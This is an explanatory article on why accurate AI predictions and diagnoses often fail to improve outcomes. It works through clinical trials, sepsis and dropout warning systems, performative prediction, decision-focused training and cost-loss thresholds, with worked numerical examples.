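# Why accurate AI judgements can still lead to bad outcomes: the steps from prediction to action

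## The steps between a judgement and an outcome

An AI system's prediction or diagnosis changes nothing by itself. It has to reach a person or machine that can act on it, early enough and in a usable form, and the action then has to work. If any of these steps fails, a correct prediction or diagnosis may leave a patient no better off.

For example, in *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*, Woznitza, Smith and colleagues tested whether software could speed up lung cancer diagnosis. Their randomised trial ran between July 2023 and December 2024 at five NHS trusts, the bodies that run England's public hospitals. Family doctors sent patients for chest X-rays, and for a randomly chosen group of these patients, the software moved abnormal-looking images to the front of the radiologists' queue. The radiologists' median time to report on an X-ray fell from 47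 hours to 34, according to University Hospitals Birmingham's *AI driven technology does not speed up lung cancer diagnosis*.

The later steps were no faster with the software. Oncology News' *AI triage shows no impact on lung cancer diagnostic timelines* reports that the median wait for a CT scan, the more detailed image that normally comes next, was 53 days in both groups. The 558 patients who turned out to have lung cancer were diagnosed after a median of 44 days with the software and 46 without it, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The CT wait is presumably longer because it also covers patients whose scans were less urgent. Treatment started no earlier, and the cancers were at a similar stage in both groups.

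Part of the reason is that thirteen hours is only about 1% of 46 days, so even if the whole saving had carried through, it would have been hard to notice. The NHS wants a patient with a suspicious X-ray to have a CT scan within 72 hours, but hospitals struggle to meet that standard, largely because they have too few radiologists, according to AuntMinnie's *Study finds that AI fails to speed lung cancer diagnosis*. The trial did not address that shortage. UCLH (2026), the London hospital trust that led the work, pointed out that the trial tested only the flag and left the rest of the care pathway unchanged. Woznitza and colleagues advised hospitals against using AI to reorder the queue in this setting.

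Some of the software's flags were wrong, and its assessments differed from the radiologists' in 30.3% of cases. Even when it correctly flagged a cancer on the first day, the patient typically waited about six weeks to hear of it.

### The seven steps

A *judgement* is what a system concludes about the world, whether a prediction, a diagnosis, a probability or a stated belief. The *action pipeline* is everything between that judgement and its effect, including rules, software, messages, people, machines and delays. The judgement and the pipeline together have seven steps, and the X-ray software illustrates all of them.

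1. Predict. The software estimates how likely it is that an image shows something abnormal.
2. Set a threshold. Somebody decides how high the estimate must be before the image counts as flagged.
3. Pass the result on. The flag moves the image up a radiologist's worklist.
4. Choose how much to do. A doctor picks between, say, a repeat X-ray in some weeks and an urgent CT scan.
5. Act in time. The scan has to fall inside the *action window*, the period during which an action can still change the outcome.
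6. Carry the action out. This takes a free scanner, staff to run it and a patient who turns up.
7. See the effect. Somebody checks whether diagnoses now come earlier and, if they do not, changes one of the other steps.

Real pipelines merge some of these steps and repeat others, and each step involves choices unrelated to the quality of the prediction. For example, *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* describes five ways hospitals pass on a prediction: pop-up alerts that block the screen until the clinician responds, scores on a dashboard, ranked lists of high-risk patients, ready-made sets of orders, and messages to a particular team. Even when the score is the same, the method can affect whether clinicians notice it. Pop-ups are hard to miss, but clinicians stop reading them if they see too many, while dashboards interrupt nobody and are easy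 to overlook.

Small failure rates also add up. If each of the six steps after the prediction succeeds 90% of the time, and the failures are independent, only about 53% of correct predictions (0.9⁶) get through all six.

A *policy* is the rule that determines which action follows from which judgement. It may be written, like a hospital protocol, or learned, like the braking pattern a neural network picks up from driving data. An *agent* is an AI system that takes actions itself, such as placing orders, calling software tools or editing files. Much of an agent's pipeline runs inside one program, which removes many of the queues and handovers found in a hospital. But an agent may still fail to act on a conclusion it has correctly reached, a failure known as the *knowing-doing gap*.

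### Scoring a prediction

Calibration, one of the two main ideas used in judging the first step, is how closely stated probabilities match frequencies. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives each of many events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen. Checking calibration takes a lot of forecasts, because no single event can show that 70% was the right probability.

The other is the *Brier score*, the mean squared difference between the forecast probabilities and what happened, where an event counts as 1 if it occurs and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. Suppose a hospital runs a model that predicts acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, and for a trial period shows the results to nobody, so that no one's treatment changes. Five patients come through:

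| Patient | Forecast | Injury? | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | yes | (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 |
| B | 80% | yes | (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 |
| C | 70% | no | (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 |
| D | 30% | no | (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09 |
| E | 10% | no | (0.1 − 0)² = 0.01 |

The squared differences add up to 0.64, and dividing by five gives a Brier score of 0.128. Patient C accounts for about three quarters of the score, because squaring gives heavy weight to confident predictions that turn out wrong. A perfect forecaster would score 0, and one who answered 50% every time would score 0.25.

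Perfectly calibrated forecasts can still be useless for deciding which patient needs attention. Two of the same five patients had an injury, so a forecaster who gave every patient 40% would be perfectly calibrated on this group without distinguishing the injured patients from the others. That forecaster's Brier score would be 0.24, barely better than the 0.25 for giving every patient 50%, because the score depends on telling cases apart as well as on calibration. It also depends on how hard the cases are, so two scores are comparable only when they come from the same questions or after some correction for difficulty.

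### What an accurate prediction is worth

Turning a probability into a decision requires a judgement of how good or bad each outcome would be. The usual method is to calculate the *expected value* of each option by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. Suppose a kidney injury does 10 units of harm, and a precaution, such as stopping a risky drug, does 1 unit of harm but halves the chance of injury. Patient D has a 30% risk of injury, so doing nothing has an expected harm of 0.3 × 10 = 3. The precaution lowers the risk to 15%, for a total expected harm of 1 + 1.5 = 2.5, so it is the better option. Patient E has a 10% risk, so the expected harm is 1 from doing nothing and 1.5 with the precaution, and doing nothing is better. With these values, the precaution reduces expected harm only when the risk of injury is above 20%.

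Suppose four hospitals use the same model, each with five new patients at those same five probabilities, and the probabilities are well calibrated. The first hospital takes the precaution for everyone above 20%, and its total expected cost is 18.5. The second uses a threshold of 50%, so it takes no precaution for the patient at 30%, and its expected cost is 19. In the third, nobody reads the alerts, and the expected cost is 28. The fourth uses the right threshold, but its alerts arrive after the damage has begun. It takes four precautions that no longer help, which raises its expected cost to 32, higher than with no model.

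The forecasts and their accuracy are identical in all four hospitals. Measures of the model alone, including the Brier score, compare forecasts with events and leave out what people did in response, so they cannot be used to tell the best hospital from the worst. In this invented case, a poor threshold does little harm and a late alert does a great deal, but the order would be different with other numbers.

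*Prediction of Acute Kidney Injury in Oncology*, a review of models for cancer patients, states, "The value of prediction depends on what happens after a high-risk result." It calls for trials of the whole process, from the data to the clinicians' response, that measure preserved kidney function and avoided hospital stays as well as how well the model ranks patients by risk.

A broader review, *AI for Health Care Quality and Patient Safety*, found that in the studies showing a real clinical benefit, the output led directly to one specific action that someone could take immediately. One system warned anaesthetists of low blood pressure, and they could respond at once. In colonoscopy, the software put its alert in the doctor's field of view at the moment of decision. Systems that predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, had less consistent results, and their alerts had to pass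 through several layers of interpretation and escalation before anyone acted. Because this pattern comes from studies of different diseases and different software, it cannot prove that the shorter path caused the benefit. Only 13 of the records in the review, or 4.7%, reported any verified measure of workflow or process, so there is little evidence about what happened between most of these predictions and the patients' outcomes.

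### How good the first step has become

In general forecasting, AI systems have nearly caught up with the best people. The forecasting platform Metaculus runs regular contests between a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best AI bots. Questions in the spring 2026 round included how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter and whether OpenAI would file for a stock market listing by mid-March (*FutureEval Spring Results*). In the summer round, the professionals led by an average of 0.26 points per question (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). If the two teams were equally good, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 94% of the time. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points.

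A statistical tie does not prove that the two sides are equal, and there are signs that the best humans still have an edge. When Metaculus ranked people and bots individually, professionals took the top four places. The result also depends on which bots are chosen, since a team of all 274 trailed the professionals by about 12 points. On a second benchmark, ForecastBench, the language model GPT-4.5 had a Brier score of 0.101 in October 2025, against 0.081 for superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records (lower is better), according to *AI forecasting in 2026*. But the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark, has since concluded in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that the gap has probably closed.

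In medical diagnosis, AI has a large reported lead over physicians. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports results for MAI-DxO, a system that coordinates language models to work through a case. On 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system named the expected diagnosis 83% of the time. Physicians did so 36% of the time with textbooks and online references and 22% without them. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

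All of these cases were simulations. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025) explains that a separate language model holds the case file and releases findings only on request. Whoever is making the diagnosis chooses the questions, orders the tests and decides when to commit to an answer. This is closer to a doctor's work than a multiple-choice exam is, and it includes some decisions about what to do next. But the case ends with the diagnosis, so nobody has to persuade a colleague, find a hospital bed or start a drug. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that Microsoft compared its system with physicians working alone, without specialist teams, and that the results do not establish any effect on patients' health. Microsoft plans a study with patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston.

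A less artificial comparison used 76 emergency cases from that same hospital. *AI outperforms human physicians on emergency diagnoses*, from Becker's Hospital Review, reports that OpenAI's o1, now an old model, named the exact diagnosis or one very close to it more often than the two physicians it was compared with. The researchers took this as a reason for urgent trials in practice, which seems right. When a model is much worse than the experts, improving the model is the obvious way to get better results. Once it matches or beats them, more of the remaining gain is likely to come from the later steps, which none of these comparisons measured.

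### Two failures that look alike

Suppose a hospital uses software to detect sepsis, and a patient dies of sepsis without getting antibiotics in time. Treatment might have prevented the death, but an outsider can't tell from the death alone what went wrong. The software may have wrongly rated the patient as low risk. Or it may have correctly raised the alarm, and the response was late, wrong or missing.

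*Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* brings together evidence on sepsis software. When outside researchers tested one widely used commercial model on 38,455 hospital stays, it detected only 33% of sepsis cases, and only 12% of its alerts were correct. Given one patient with sepsis and one without, the model scored the patient with sepsis higher 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A faster response team would not have fixed this, because two thirds of the patients who needed the team never triggered an alert.

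Research on a different system, TREWS, compared patients by how quickly clinicians responded to its alerts. Among 6,877 patients with sepsis in five hospitals, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower where a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours, after adjustment for other differences between the patients. All five hospitals used the same software, so the patients differed in the response they received and not in the system that flagged them. The quicker response may not account for the whole difference in mortality, because it was not assigned at random and clinicians may have been quickest with patients who already had better prospects.

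To tell a failure of the model from a failure in the steps after the prediction, an investigator needs a record of what the system concluded while there was still time to act. Even with that record, a single case is rarely enough, because bad luck can look like either failure. About one in ten patients with a well-calibrated 10% risk of kidney injury will develop it, even if the forecast and the decision not to intervene were both sound. Across many cases, poor calibration or an inability to tell sick patients from healthy ones points to the model, while poor results despite sound forecasts point to the later steps.

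The remedies also differ. A system that misjudges the world needs better data, better training or a different model, and researchers have written extensively about those problems. The discussion below covers only the second failure, in which the system's judgement was right but the action was wrong.

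## Checking that the prediction answers the question the action poses

A doctor with more patients than treatment places needs to know who would gain most from treatment. Risk models usually predict who is most likely to have a bad outcome, which is a different question. Even if every prediction is correct, the patients at highest risk may be the ones who would gain least from treatment.

Suppose a hospital has 200 patients but can treat only 100 of them. Half are like patient A, whose risk of a bad outcome is 80% without treatment and 78% with it. The other half are like patient B, whose risk is 30% without treatment and 10% with it.

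| Who gets the places | Bad outcomes, A | Bad outcomes, B | Total | Prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 80 | 30 | 110 | 0 |
| Highest risk first (A) | 78 | 30 | 108 | 2 |
| Largest effect first (B) | 80 | 10 | 90 | 20 |

Ranking by risk prevents 2 bad outcomes, while ranking by the effect of treatment prevents 20. The risk figures are exact in both cases, so a more accurate risk model could not reduce this difference.

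The kidney example above avoided this problem by assuming that the precaution halves everyone's risk, so the patients at highest risk also benefit most. Ranking patients by risk works whenever the benefit rises with the risk, but it fails when those at highest risk are too sick for the treatment to help, or when the treatment doesn't address the cause of their risk.

Effects are also harder to learn than risks. A predicted risk can be compared with what happened to the patient, but checking a predicted effect would require knowing the same patient's outcome both with and without the treatment, and nobody ever sees both.

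### An accurate model that does harm

A model can make patients worse off and still look accurate afterwards. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) demonstrates this with a hypothetical cancer centre that gives radiotherapy to all its end-stage patients, to ease their illness rather than cure it. The treatment has side effects, so experts advise giving it to fewer people. The centre decides to keep it for the patients likely to live longest, assuming that for them the side effects are worth bearing.

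Researchers then use the centre's past records to build a model that predicts six-month survival from tumour growth rate. Fast-growing tumours are more aggressive, so the model correctly predicts shorter survival for patients who have them, and the centre stops treating those patients. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, and in this example slow-growing ones do not respond at all, so the centre now treats only patients who do not benefit.

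Accuracy measures can improve while more patients die. Suppose there are 100 patients with each kind of tumour. Under the old policy, 60 of the slow-growing group and 40 of the fast-growing group survive six months, and the model has learned these rates exactly. Under the new policy, 60 and 25 survive, so 15 more people die within six months. Yet the *AUC* (area under the curve), the usual measure of how well a model tells patients apart, rises from 0.60 to 0.68. Here the AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen survivor has a higher predicted survival than a randomly chosen non-survivor, with ties counting as half. The Brier score also improves, from 0.24 to 0.225, because more of the patients with poor forecasts now die.

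A calibration check would detect the change, because the model still gives the fast-growing group a 40% chance of survival and only 25% survive. But the standard response to poor calibration is to retrain the model on recent data. The retrained model would predict 25%, which would be correct under the new policy, and the centre would keep withholding radiotherapy from the same people.

The formal result covers a deliberately simple setting:

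- The model uses one yes-or-no feature, such as fast or slow growth, and there is one treatment to give or withhold.
- The old policy treated everybody or nobody.
- The new policy treats only the group whose predicted chance of the outcome is above a threshold.
- The mix of patients stays the same, and neither group's outcome is certain.

If the treatment never makes the predicted outcome less likely, the AUC after deployment stays the same or rises. The new policy does harm if it withdraws the treatment from a group that benefited or gives it to a group that it hurts. The radiotherapy example meets both conditions. Neither condition depends on the model's accuracy on past data, so high accuracy there gives no protection against harm. In simulations, van Amsterdam and colleagues found harm alongside a rising AUC when treatment effects were of ordinary size and did not differ greatly between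 the groups.

The reverse can happen too. If doctors start treating high-risk patients and the treatment works, fewer of those patients have the bad outcome, and the model looks worse at telling patients apart. A hospital that monitored only the AUC might withdraw a model that was saving lives. In this simple setting, the meaning of a change in AUC depends on whom the new policy treats and what doctors did before:

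| New policy treats | Old policy treated | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients at high risk of a bad outcome | Nobody | Harmful | Beneficial |
| Patients at high risk of a bad outcome | Everybody | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Patients with a good outlook | Nobody | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Patients with a good outlook | Everybody | Harmful | Beneficial |

Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that if a model is well calibrated both before and after deployment, it was useless for the decision. For each group, either the treatment stayed the same or the change in treatment had no effect on outcomes. When a useful model changes outcomes, its original probabilities no longer match them.

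Real hospitals rarely treat everybody or nobody, and real models use many features, so the table is only a rough guide. But the underlying situation is realistic, since doctors already use prognostic scores in small cell lung cancer to avoid overtreating patients with a poor outlook. The proof does not show how often such scores do harm.

*From algorithms to action* (van Amsterdam, de Jong and colleagues, 2024) recommends *prediction under intervention*, which means predicting each patient's outcome under each treatment the doctor could choose. For patients A and B above, such a model would give all four percentages. But it needs data in which no unmeasured factor influenced both the choice of treatment and the outcome. In lung cancer, for instance, older patients are less likely to get surgery, and age also affects survival. A model that ignored age would overestimate the benefit of surgery,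 because the patients who had it tended to be younger. Random assignment removes this problem, but most individual trials are too small to show how a treatment's effect varies with many patient characteristics at once.

Data from an ordinary randomised trial can help to test a proposed policy. Researchers average the outcomes of the patients whose random assignment matched what the policy would have recommended. This assumes that doctors would follow the policy, which only a trial of the whole pipeline can check.

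### When predictions change what they predict

The radiotherapy model is one case of a wider problem. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call a prediction *performative* if acting on it influences the outcome. Their main example is a bank that charges a loan applicant a high interest rate because it predicts that the applicant is likely to default. The high rate makes the loan harder to repay, which raises the risk of default. Traffic forecasts also affect traffic, because drivers avoid the roads where they expect jams.

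Ordinary machine learning assumes that the data come from a fixed source. Perdomo and colleagues instead let the data depend on the model in use. They write D(θ) for the distribution of cases and outcomes that results from using a model with settings θ. The model's *performative risk* is its average error on D(θ).

Organisations usually retrain their models when the data shift, but when predictions are performative, each new model shifts the data again. Repeated retraining may settle at a *performatively stable* model, one that retraining would leave unchanged. It is guaranteed to settle if the error measure is smooth and strongly convex (curved enough), and if small changes in the model cause only small enough changes in the data. If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never settle.

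A stable model does not always have the lowest error. Perdomo and colleagues show this with a biased coin, and the same mathematics can describe loans. Suppose half of all borrowers belong to a riskier group, and 60% of them would default if the bank scored their risk of default at 50%. Every point the bank adds to the score raises their default rate by a quarter of a point. If the bank scores them at 60%, then 62.5% of them default, so the bank retrains and predicts 62.5%, which raises defaults a little further. The process settles at 63.3%, where the score equals the default rate. The safer group is a mirror image and settles at 36.7%.

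The scores with the lowest squared error are 70% and 30%. They are wrong, since 65% and 35% of the two groups then default, but they move the groups' default rates further apart, which makes the outcomes easier to predict. The average squared error falls from 0.232 to 0.230. A bank that cared only about predictive error would therefore prefer scores that cause more defaults in the riskier group.

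How much this matters depends on how strongly people respond to the predictions. Perdomo and colleagues prove that the stable models and the lowest-error models lie close together under somewhat different conditions, which also include strong convexity. Without such conditions they can be far apart, which led Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, to develop methods that minimise performative risk directly. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of the field, describes a simpler adjustment that slows retraining to prevent large jumps between successive models. This helps retraining settle on a stable model, but a bank or hospital would still have to check that that model is good for the people concerned.

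### Knowing who needs help but not which help

The examples so far involve one treatment to give or withhold. Schools and hospitals usually have several kinds of help to offer, and a risk score does not show which one a person needs. *On the Actionability of Outcome Prediction* (Liu, Barocas and colleagues, 2023) compares what a decision-maker should measure to choose the best action with what best predicts the outcome.

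One of their examples concerns students who may drop out of college because they lack the calculus their course requires or work too many hours at a job. Tutoring fixes the first problem and financial aid the second. In a simplified version with 160 students, 90 have neither problem and will stay. Another 30 lack only the calculus, 30 lack only the money and 10 lack both. The college can give each student one kind of help, which costs 0.3 units, and keeping a student is worth 1 unit.

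| What the college knows | Students tutored | Extra students who stay | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly who will leave | 70 | 30 | 9 |
| Who lacks the calculus | 40 | 30 | 18 |
| Who lacks only the calculus | 30 | 30 | 21 |

A perfect prediction of who will leave is the least useful. It identifies 70 students but gives no reason to choose tutoring over financial aid, so whichever the college picks, it wastes the help on 40 of them. The third kind of information is the most useful for deciding what to do, even though it is the least accurate at predicting who leaves, with 40 errors among the 160 students.

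Liu and colleagues prove that, in a model where every factor is either present or absent, predicting the outcome is the best single guide to action only if there is a *sufficient action*, one that produces a good outcome for everybody who would otherwise have a bad one. Real interventions can only approach this strict condition. It may help to explain why, in the review of healthcare AI described earlier, the systems with a real clinical benefit were those whose output led directly to one specific action.

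The theorem also makes the decision-maker's task easier by assuming that the college already knows how each factor affects the outcome and can measure any combination of factors. Its comparison of measurements applies when the college can afford only a few, so a risk score that costs almost nothing could still be useful for deciding which students should take a diagnostic test.

### Wisconsin's dropout warnings

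Wisconsin ran a system of this kind, the Dropout Early Warning System, for more than a decade. Each year it used over 40 facts about students and their schools to estimate the chance that each public school student in grades 5 to 8 would graduate from high school on time. It labelled about 11% of students high-risk and 6% moderate-risk. School staff could look up the labels online, and the state recommended attending to high-risk students first.

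*Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) evaluated the system using records of about 215,000 eighth-graders. The system ranked students well, with an AUC of 0.80. Nearly 97% of students labelled low-risk graduated on time, compared with 83% of the moderate-risk group and fewer than 70% of the high-risk group.

The predicted probabilities of graduating were too low, especially for White students. Among students who actually had an 80% chance of graduating, White students had scores of around 35% and non-White students around 60%. A school that started with the lowest scores would have reached these White students first, although both groups needed help equally.

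To find out whether the labels helped, the researchers used a *regression discontinuity design*, which compares people just on either side of a cut-off. The system gave each score a margin of error of about three percentage points, and labelled a student high-risk if even the top of that range was below 78.5%. Students just above and just below this cut-off were nearly identical apart from the label, so a sudden difference in their graduation rates would probably be due to the label.

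Being classed as high rather than moderate risk raised a student's chance of graduating on time by an estimated 4.8 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval ran from a fall of 2 points to a rise of 11.6. The estimate for being classed as moderate rather than low risk was 2.2 points, and that interval also included zero. A five-point effect would be large, about the difference between a Wisconsin school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th, but the study can neither confirm it nor rule it out. The results also apply only to students near the cut-off, since those at much higher risk might have gained more or less.

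Lack of use does not seem to explain the result, since about two thirds of districts logged on regularly and the main estimates already leave out those that never did. Perdomo and colleagues conjecture that schools lacked the guidance and resources to turn a high-risk label into effective help. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out that the state gave schools no prescriptive guidelines for acting on the scores and kept no systematic record of what they did. Without that record, nobody could learn which kind of help worked for which students.

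The researchers also doubt that individual scores were necessary. They trained one model on all the available data and another only on facts about schools and districts, such as school size and local income. Of the 11% of students the first model rated most at risk, 61% graduated on time. For the second model, the figure was 68%. If extra help raises each of these students' chance of graduating on time by five percentage points, helping either group produces the same number of additional graduates. Five of the state's more than 500 high schools account for 10% of all dropouts, so the state could find many of the students in need without any machine learning.

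This comparison assumes that help works equally well for every student who is not already almost certain to graduate. As far as their data could show, the researchers found no evidence that a label's effect varied between groups, such as non-White or low-income students, but they checked only students near the cut-off. Students on the school-based list had better attendance and test scores than those on the other list, which might make them easier to help. The school-based list also overlooks struggling students in successful schools. The main conclusion is that Wisconsin could already identify students at risk but lacked evidence about how to change their prospects, and this holds whichever list is better.

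### Training on the cost of decisions

A mismatch between prediction and action can also arise during training. In *The Losing Winner*, Jang, Kim and Zhang (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small language model, on daily Bitcoin prices, trading volumes and technical indicators to classify the next day's market as rising, flat or falling. They first trained it on correct answers and then used reinforcement learning, with one point for a correct classification and none for a wrong one. The trained model was more accurate than a baseline without this training, but it earned a lower return in simulated trading.

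Jang and colleagues blame the reward, which ignored how far the price moved and how much risk a trade involved. Suppose two traders stake the same amount each day for ten days, and the price moves by 0.5% on nine of them and by 8% on the other. A trader who calls the nine small moves correctly and the big one wrongly is 90% accurate but loses about 3.5%. Another who calls the big move and five of the small ones correctly is 60% accurate but gains about 8.5%. Varying the stakes could widen the gap. The experiment shows that accuracy and profit can move in opposite directions, but it covered only one small model and one volatile asset, so it doesn't show that they usually do.

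One remedy is to train the model on the quality of the decisions that follow from its predictions. Elmachtoub and Grigas (2017) set out a general method in *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"*. In the standard approach, a model predicts unknown quantities, such as travel times, and separate software uses them to find the best decision, such as a route. The model is trained to make its predictions as close as possible to the true values, regardless of how they will be used. Elmachtoub and Grigas instead train it to minimize how much worse the chosen decision is than the best possible one, judged by the true values.

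For example, suppose route 1 takes 30 minutes and route 2 takes 40. A model that predicts 36 and 35 minutes is fairly close on both, but it sends the driver down route 2 and wastes 10 minutes. A model that predicts 45 and 60 minutes is much further off, but it sends the driver down the faster route. Standard training selects the first model because its predictions are closer, while training to minimize the time lost to bad route choices selects the second.

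The new target is difficult to use directly. Most small changes to a prediction leave the chosen route and its cost the same, but occasionally one changes the route and the cost jumps. The target therefore doesn't show which way to adjust a model when training it in small steps. Elmachtoub and Grigas derive a smoother substitute that is never lower than the true decision cost. They prove that minimising the substitute also minimises the decision cost if the distribution of costs is fully known, continuous and symmetric around its average.

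In experiments on finding the shortest path, the advantage grew as the model became less suited to the data. When the true relationship was far from linear, a simple linear model trained this way even beat the much more flexible random forest. This makes sense because a model that can't avoid errors does less harm if those errors don't affect the decision.

*Smart Predict–then–Optimize Paradigm for Portfolio Optimization in Real Markets* (2026) applies Elmachtoub and Grigas's method to investment. Nordqvist (2026) describes another 2026 system in *Why more accurate AI forecasts don't always make better investment decisions*. Yoontae Hwang and Stefan Zohren built this model, which calculates the share of money to put in each stock directly from past prices, without a separate forecast. They trained it to limit losses in the worst cases, tuned it on data up to 2019 and tested it on prices from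 2020 to 2024.

The main measure was the Sharpe ratio, which divides an investment's return by its volatility. With 40 large American stocks, the new model scored 0.672, compared with 0.490 for the best of eight systems that forecast returns first and then chose a portfolio. With 50 stocks, the scores were 0.772 and 0.532. Splitting the money equally among the stocks, with no forecast, scored 0.576 and 0.601, better than the forecast-first systems in both tests.

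The results come from historical data, not live trading, and the new model did not outperform the others in every comparison. It also represents price histories and the relationships between stocks differently, so the change in training target may explain only part of its advantage.

Training on decision cost has a more basic limit outside finance. Elmachtoub and Grigas assume that the training data contain the true cost of every option, including those nobody chose. This is reasonable for stocks, because a stock's price is public whether or not a particular investor bought it. But a hospital's records contain only the outcome of the treatment each patient received. The cancer centre could not correct its mistake by changing the training target alone, because it would still need to estimate how the untreated patients would have fared with radiotherapy.

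### Getting the costs wrong

Any method that weighs outcomes also depends on the values people assign to them. Bontempi (2023) argues in *Between accurate prediction and poor decision making* that researchers put too much effort into estimating probabilities and too little into estimating these values, or *utilities*.

Suppose a patient has a 20% risk of an illness. Leaving the illness untreated does 10 units of harm, treating a healthy patient does 1, and the right choice does none. The expected harm is 2 without treatment (0.2 × 10) and 0.8 with it (0.8 × 1), so the doctor should treat. A hospital that knows the risk exactly but puts the harm of a missed illness at 3 would compare 0.6 with 0.8 and decide not to treat, which raises the true expected harm from 0.8 to 2. If it had the harms right, it would make the same mistake only by estimating the risk at less than about 9%.

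Bontempi analyses the general form of this choice, with two possible states of the world and two actions. The expected loss from estimation errors is the probability that they lead to the wrong action, multiplied by the difference between the two actions' true expected costs. In his calculations and simulations, errors in the costs often did more damage than errors of the same size in the probability of the states. In some cases, errors in the costs made the expected loss three times as high as it needed to be.

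The comparison between the two kinds of error is less reliable than it looks, because probabilities always lie between 0 and 1 but the scale for costs is arbitrary. Bontempi used costs of around 0.3 and 0.5, so an error of 0.2 was very large relative to them. If the same costs were expressed as 30 and 50, an error of 0.2 would hardly matter. On any scale, though, perfect probabilities cannot make up for badly wrong costs.

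Training a model on decision cost makes this problem harder to spot. A hospital that keeps its predictions separate from its costs can correct an understated cost without changing the model. If it has trained the model on that cost, the mistake also affects the predictions, and the hospital has to retrain the model to correct it.

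## Deciding how probable something must be before acting

Once someone has put a value on each outcome, a short calculation shows how probable an event must be to justify a precaution. Meteorologists call this the cost-loss model. Suppose a precaution against bad weather costs C and prevents a loss of L. Anyone who takes it pays C whether or not the bad weather comes. Without it, a person loses L if the bad weather comes, so their expected loss is p × L, where p is the probability of bad weather. The precaution is worth taking when p × L is greater than C, or when p is greater than C/L. The ratio C/L is the *decision threshold*.

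Two people with the same forecast can have very different thresholds for acting on it. A fruit grower can heat an orchard overnight for £500, and a frost would destroy £10,000 of blossom, so the grower's threshold is 5%. A builder would lose £4,000 by postponing a concrete pour, and a frost would ruin £10,000 of work, so the builder's threshold is 40%. If the forecast gives a 20% chance of frost, each faces an expected loss of £2,000 without the precaution. The grower should light the heaters and the builder should pour the concrete, so a frost warning that gave no probability would mislead one of them.

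However accurate a forecast is, it has no value if its probability never crosses the threshold at which someone would act. CAWCR, an Australian weather and climate research body, gives the example of forecasting clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season. It also suggests that forecasters may be justified in deliberately over-forecasting a rare event, such as fog at an airport, when missing it would have serious consequences. But an airport that receives the forecaster's actual probabilities can get the same protection by setting a low threshold, and other users can still trust the forecast.

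### Actions that may fail or cannot be undone

Many precautions work only some of the time. If a precaution prevents a fraction e of the expected loss, the threshold rises to C/(e × L). For a grower whose heaters save only half the blossom, the threshold is 10% instead of 5%. The 20% threshold in the earlier kidney example comes from the same rule. When C is larger than e × L, the precaution isn't worth taking even if the event is certain.

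Taking an action that cannot be undone also gives up the chance to decide later with better information. Suppose an organiser can cancel an outdoor concert today for £30,000, and a storm during the concert would cost £100,000. Today's forecast gives a 40% chance of a storm, which is above the 30% threshold for cancelling. By tomorrow, the forecast will have moved to either 80% or 0%, with equal probability, and cancelling then will cost £35,000. Cancelling today costs £30,000, and going ahead has an expected cost of £40,000. Waiting has an expected cost of £17,500, because half the time there will be no need to cancel. Cancelling today would be the better choice only if cancelling tomorrow cost more than £60,000.

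### Net benefit

Doctors use a version of the threshold rule that separates the benefit of treating a patient who has a disease from the harm of treating one who doesn't. *Decision curve analysis revisited* derives the threshold as the harm divided by the sum of the harm and the benefit. If the benefit is nine times the harm, the threshold is 1/(1 + 9), or 10%.

In 2006, Vickers and Elkin turned this threshold into a way of scoring prediction models. Their method, decision curve analysis, compares a model with the simple alternatives of treating everybody and treating nobody, as *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* explains. The score is called *net benefit*, and for a threshold t and n patients it is:

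net benefit = (true positives / n) − (false positives / n) × t/(1 − t)

The model flags some patients who are ill (true positives) and some who are healthy (false positives). The last term converts false positives into the same units as true positives. At a threshold of 10% it equals 1/9, so the harm of nine unnecessary treatments equals the benefit of one necessary treatment.

Suppose two models each assess 1,000 patients, of whom 100 are ill, and flag everyone whose predicted risk is at least 10%.

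| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Ill patients flagged | 40 | 90 |
| Healthy patients flagged | 10 | 200 |
| Patients classified correctly | 93% | 79% |
| Net benefit at a 10% threshold | 0.039 | 0.068 |

Model A is much more accurate, but model B is more useful. Its net benefit is equivalent to finding 68 ill patients per thousand with no false alarms, compared with 39 for model A. A model that flagged nobody would be 90% accurate and have a net benefit of zero. If a harsher treatment raised the threshold to 50% and each model still flagged the same patients, model A would be better, with a net benefit of 0.03, compared with −0.11 for model B.

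Good ranking doesn't guarantee a high net benefit either. *Decision curve analysis*, a paper on the statistics of the method, cites a comparison of two models for predicting prostate cancer on biopsy. One ranked patients better, with an AUC of 0.67 against 0.61, but its probabilities were somewhat miscalibrated. Suppose a model estimates everyone's risk at half its true value. Its ranking and AUC stay the same, but if 300 men in a group of 1,000 have a true risk of 16%, the model gives them 8%. At a 10% threshold, none of them get a biopsy, and 48 cancers go undetected.

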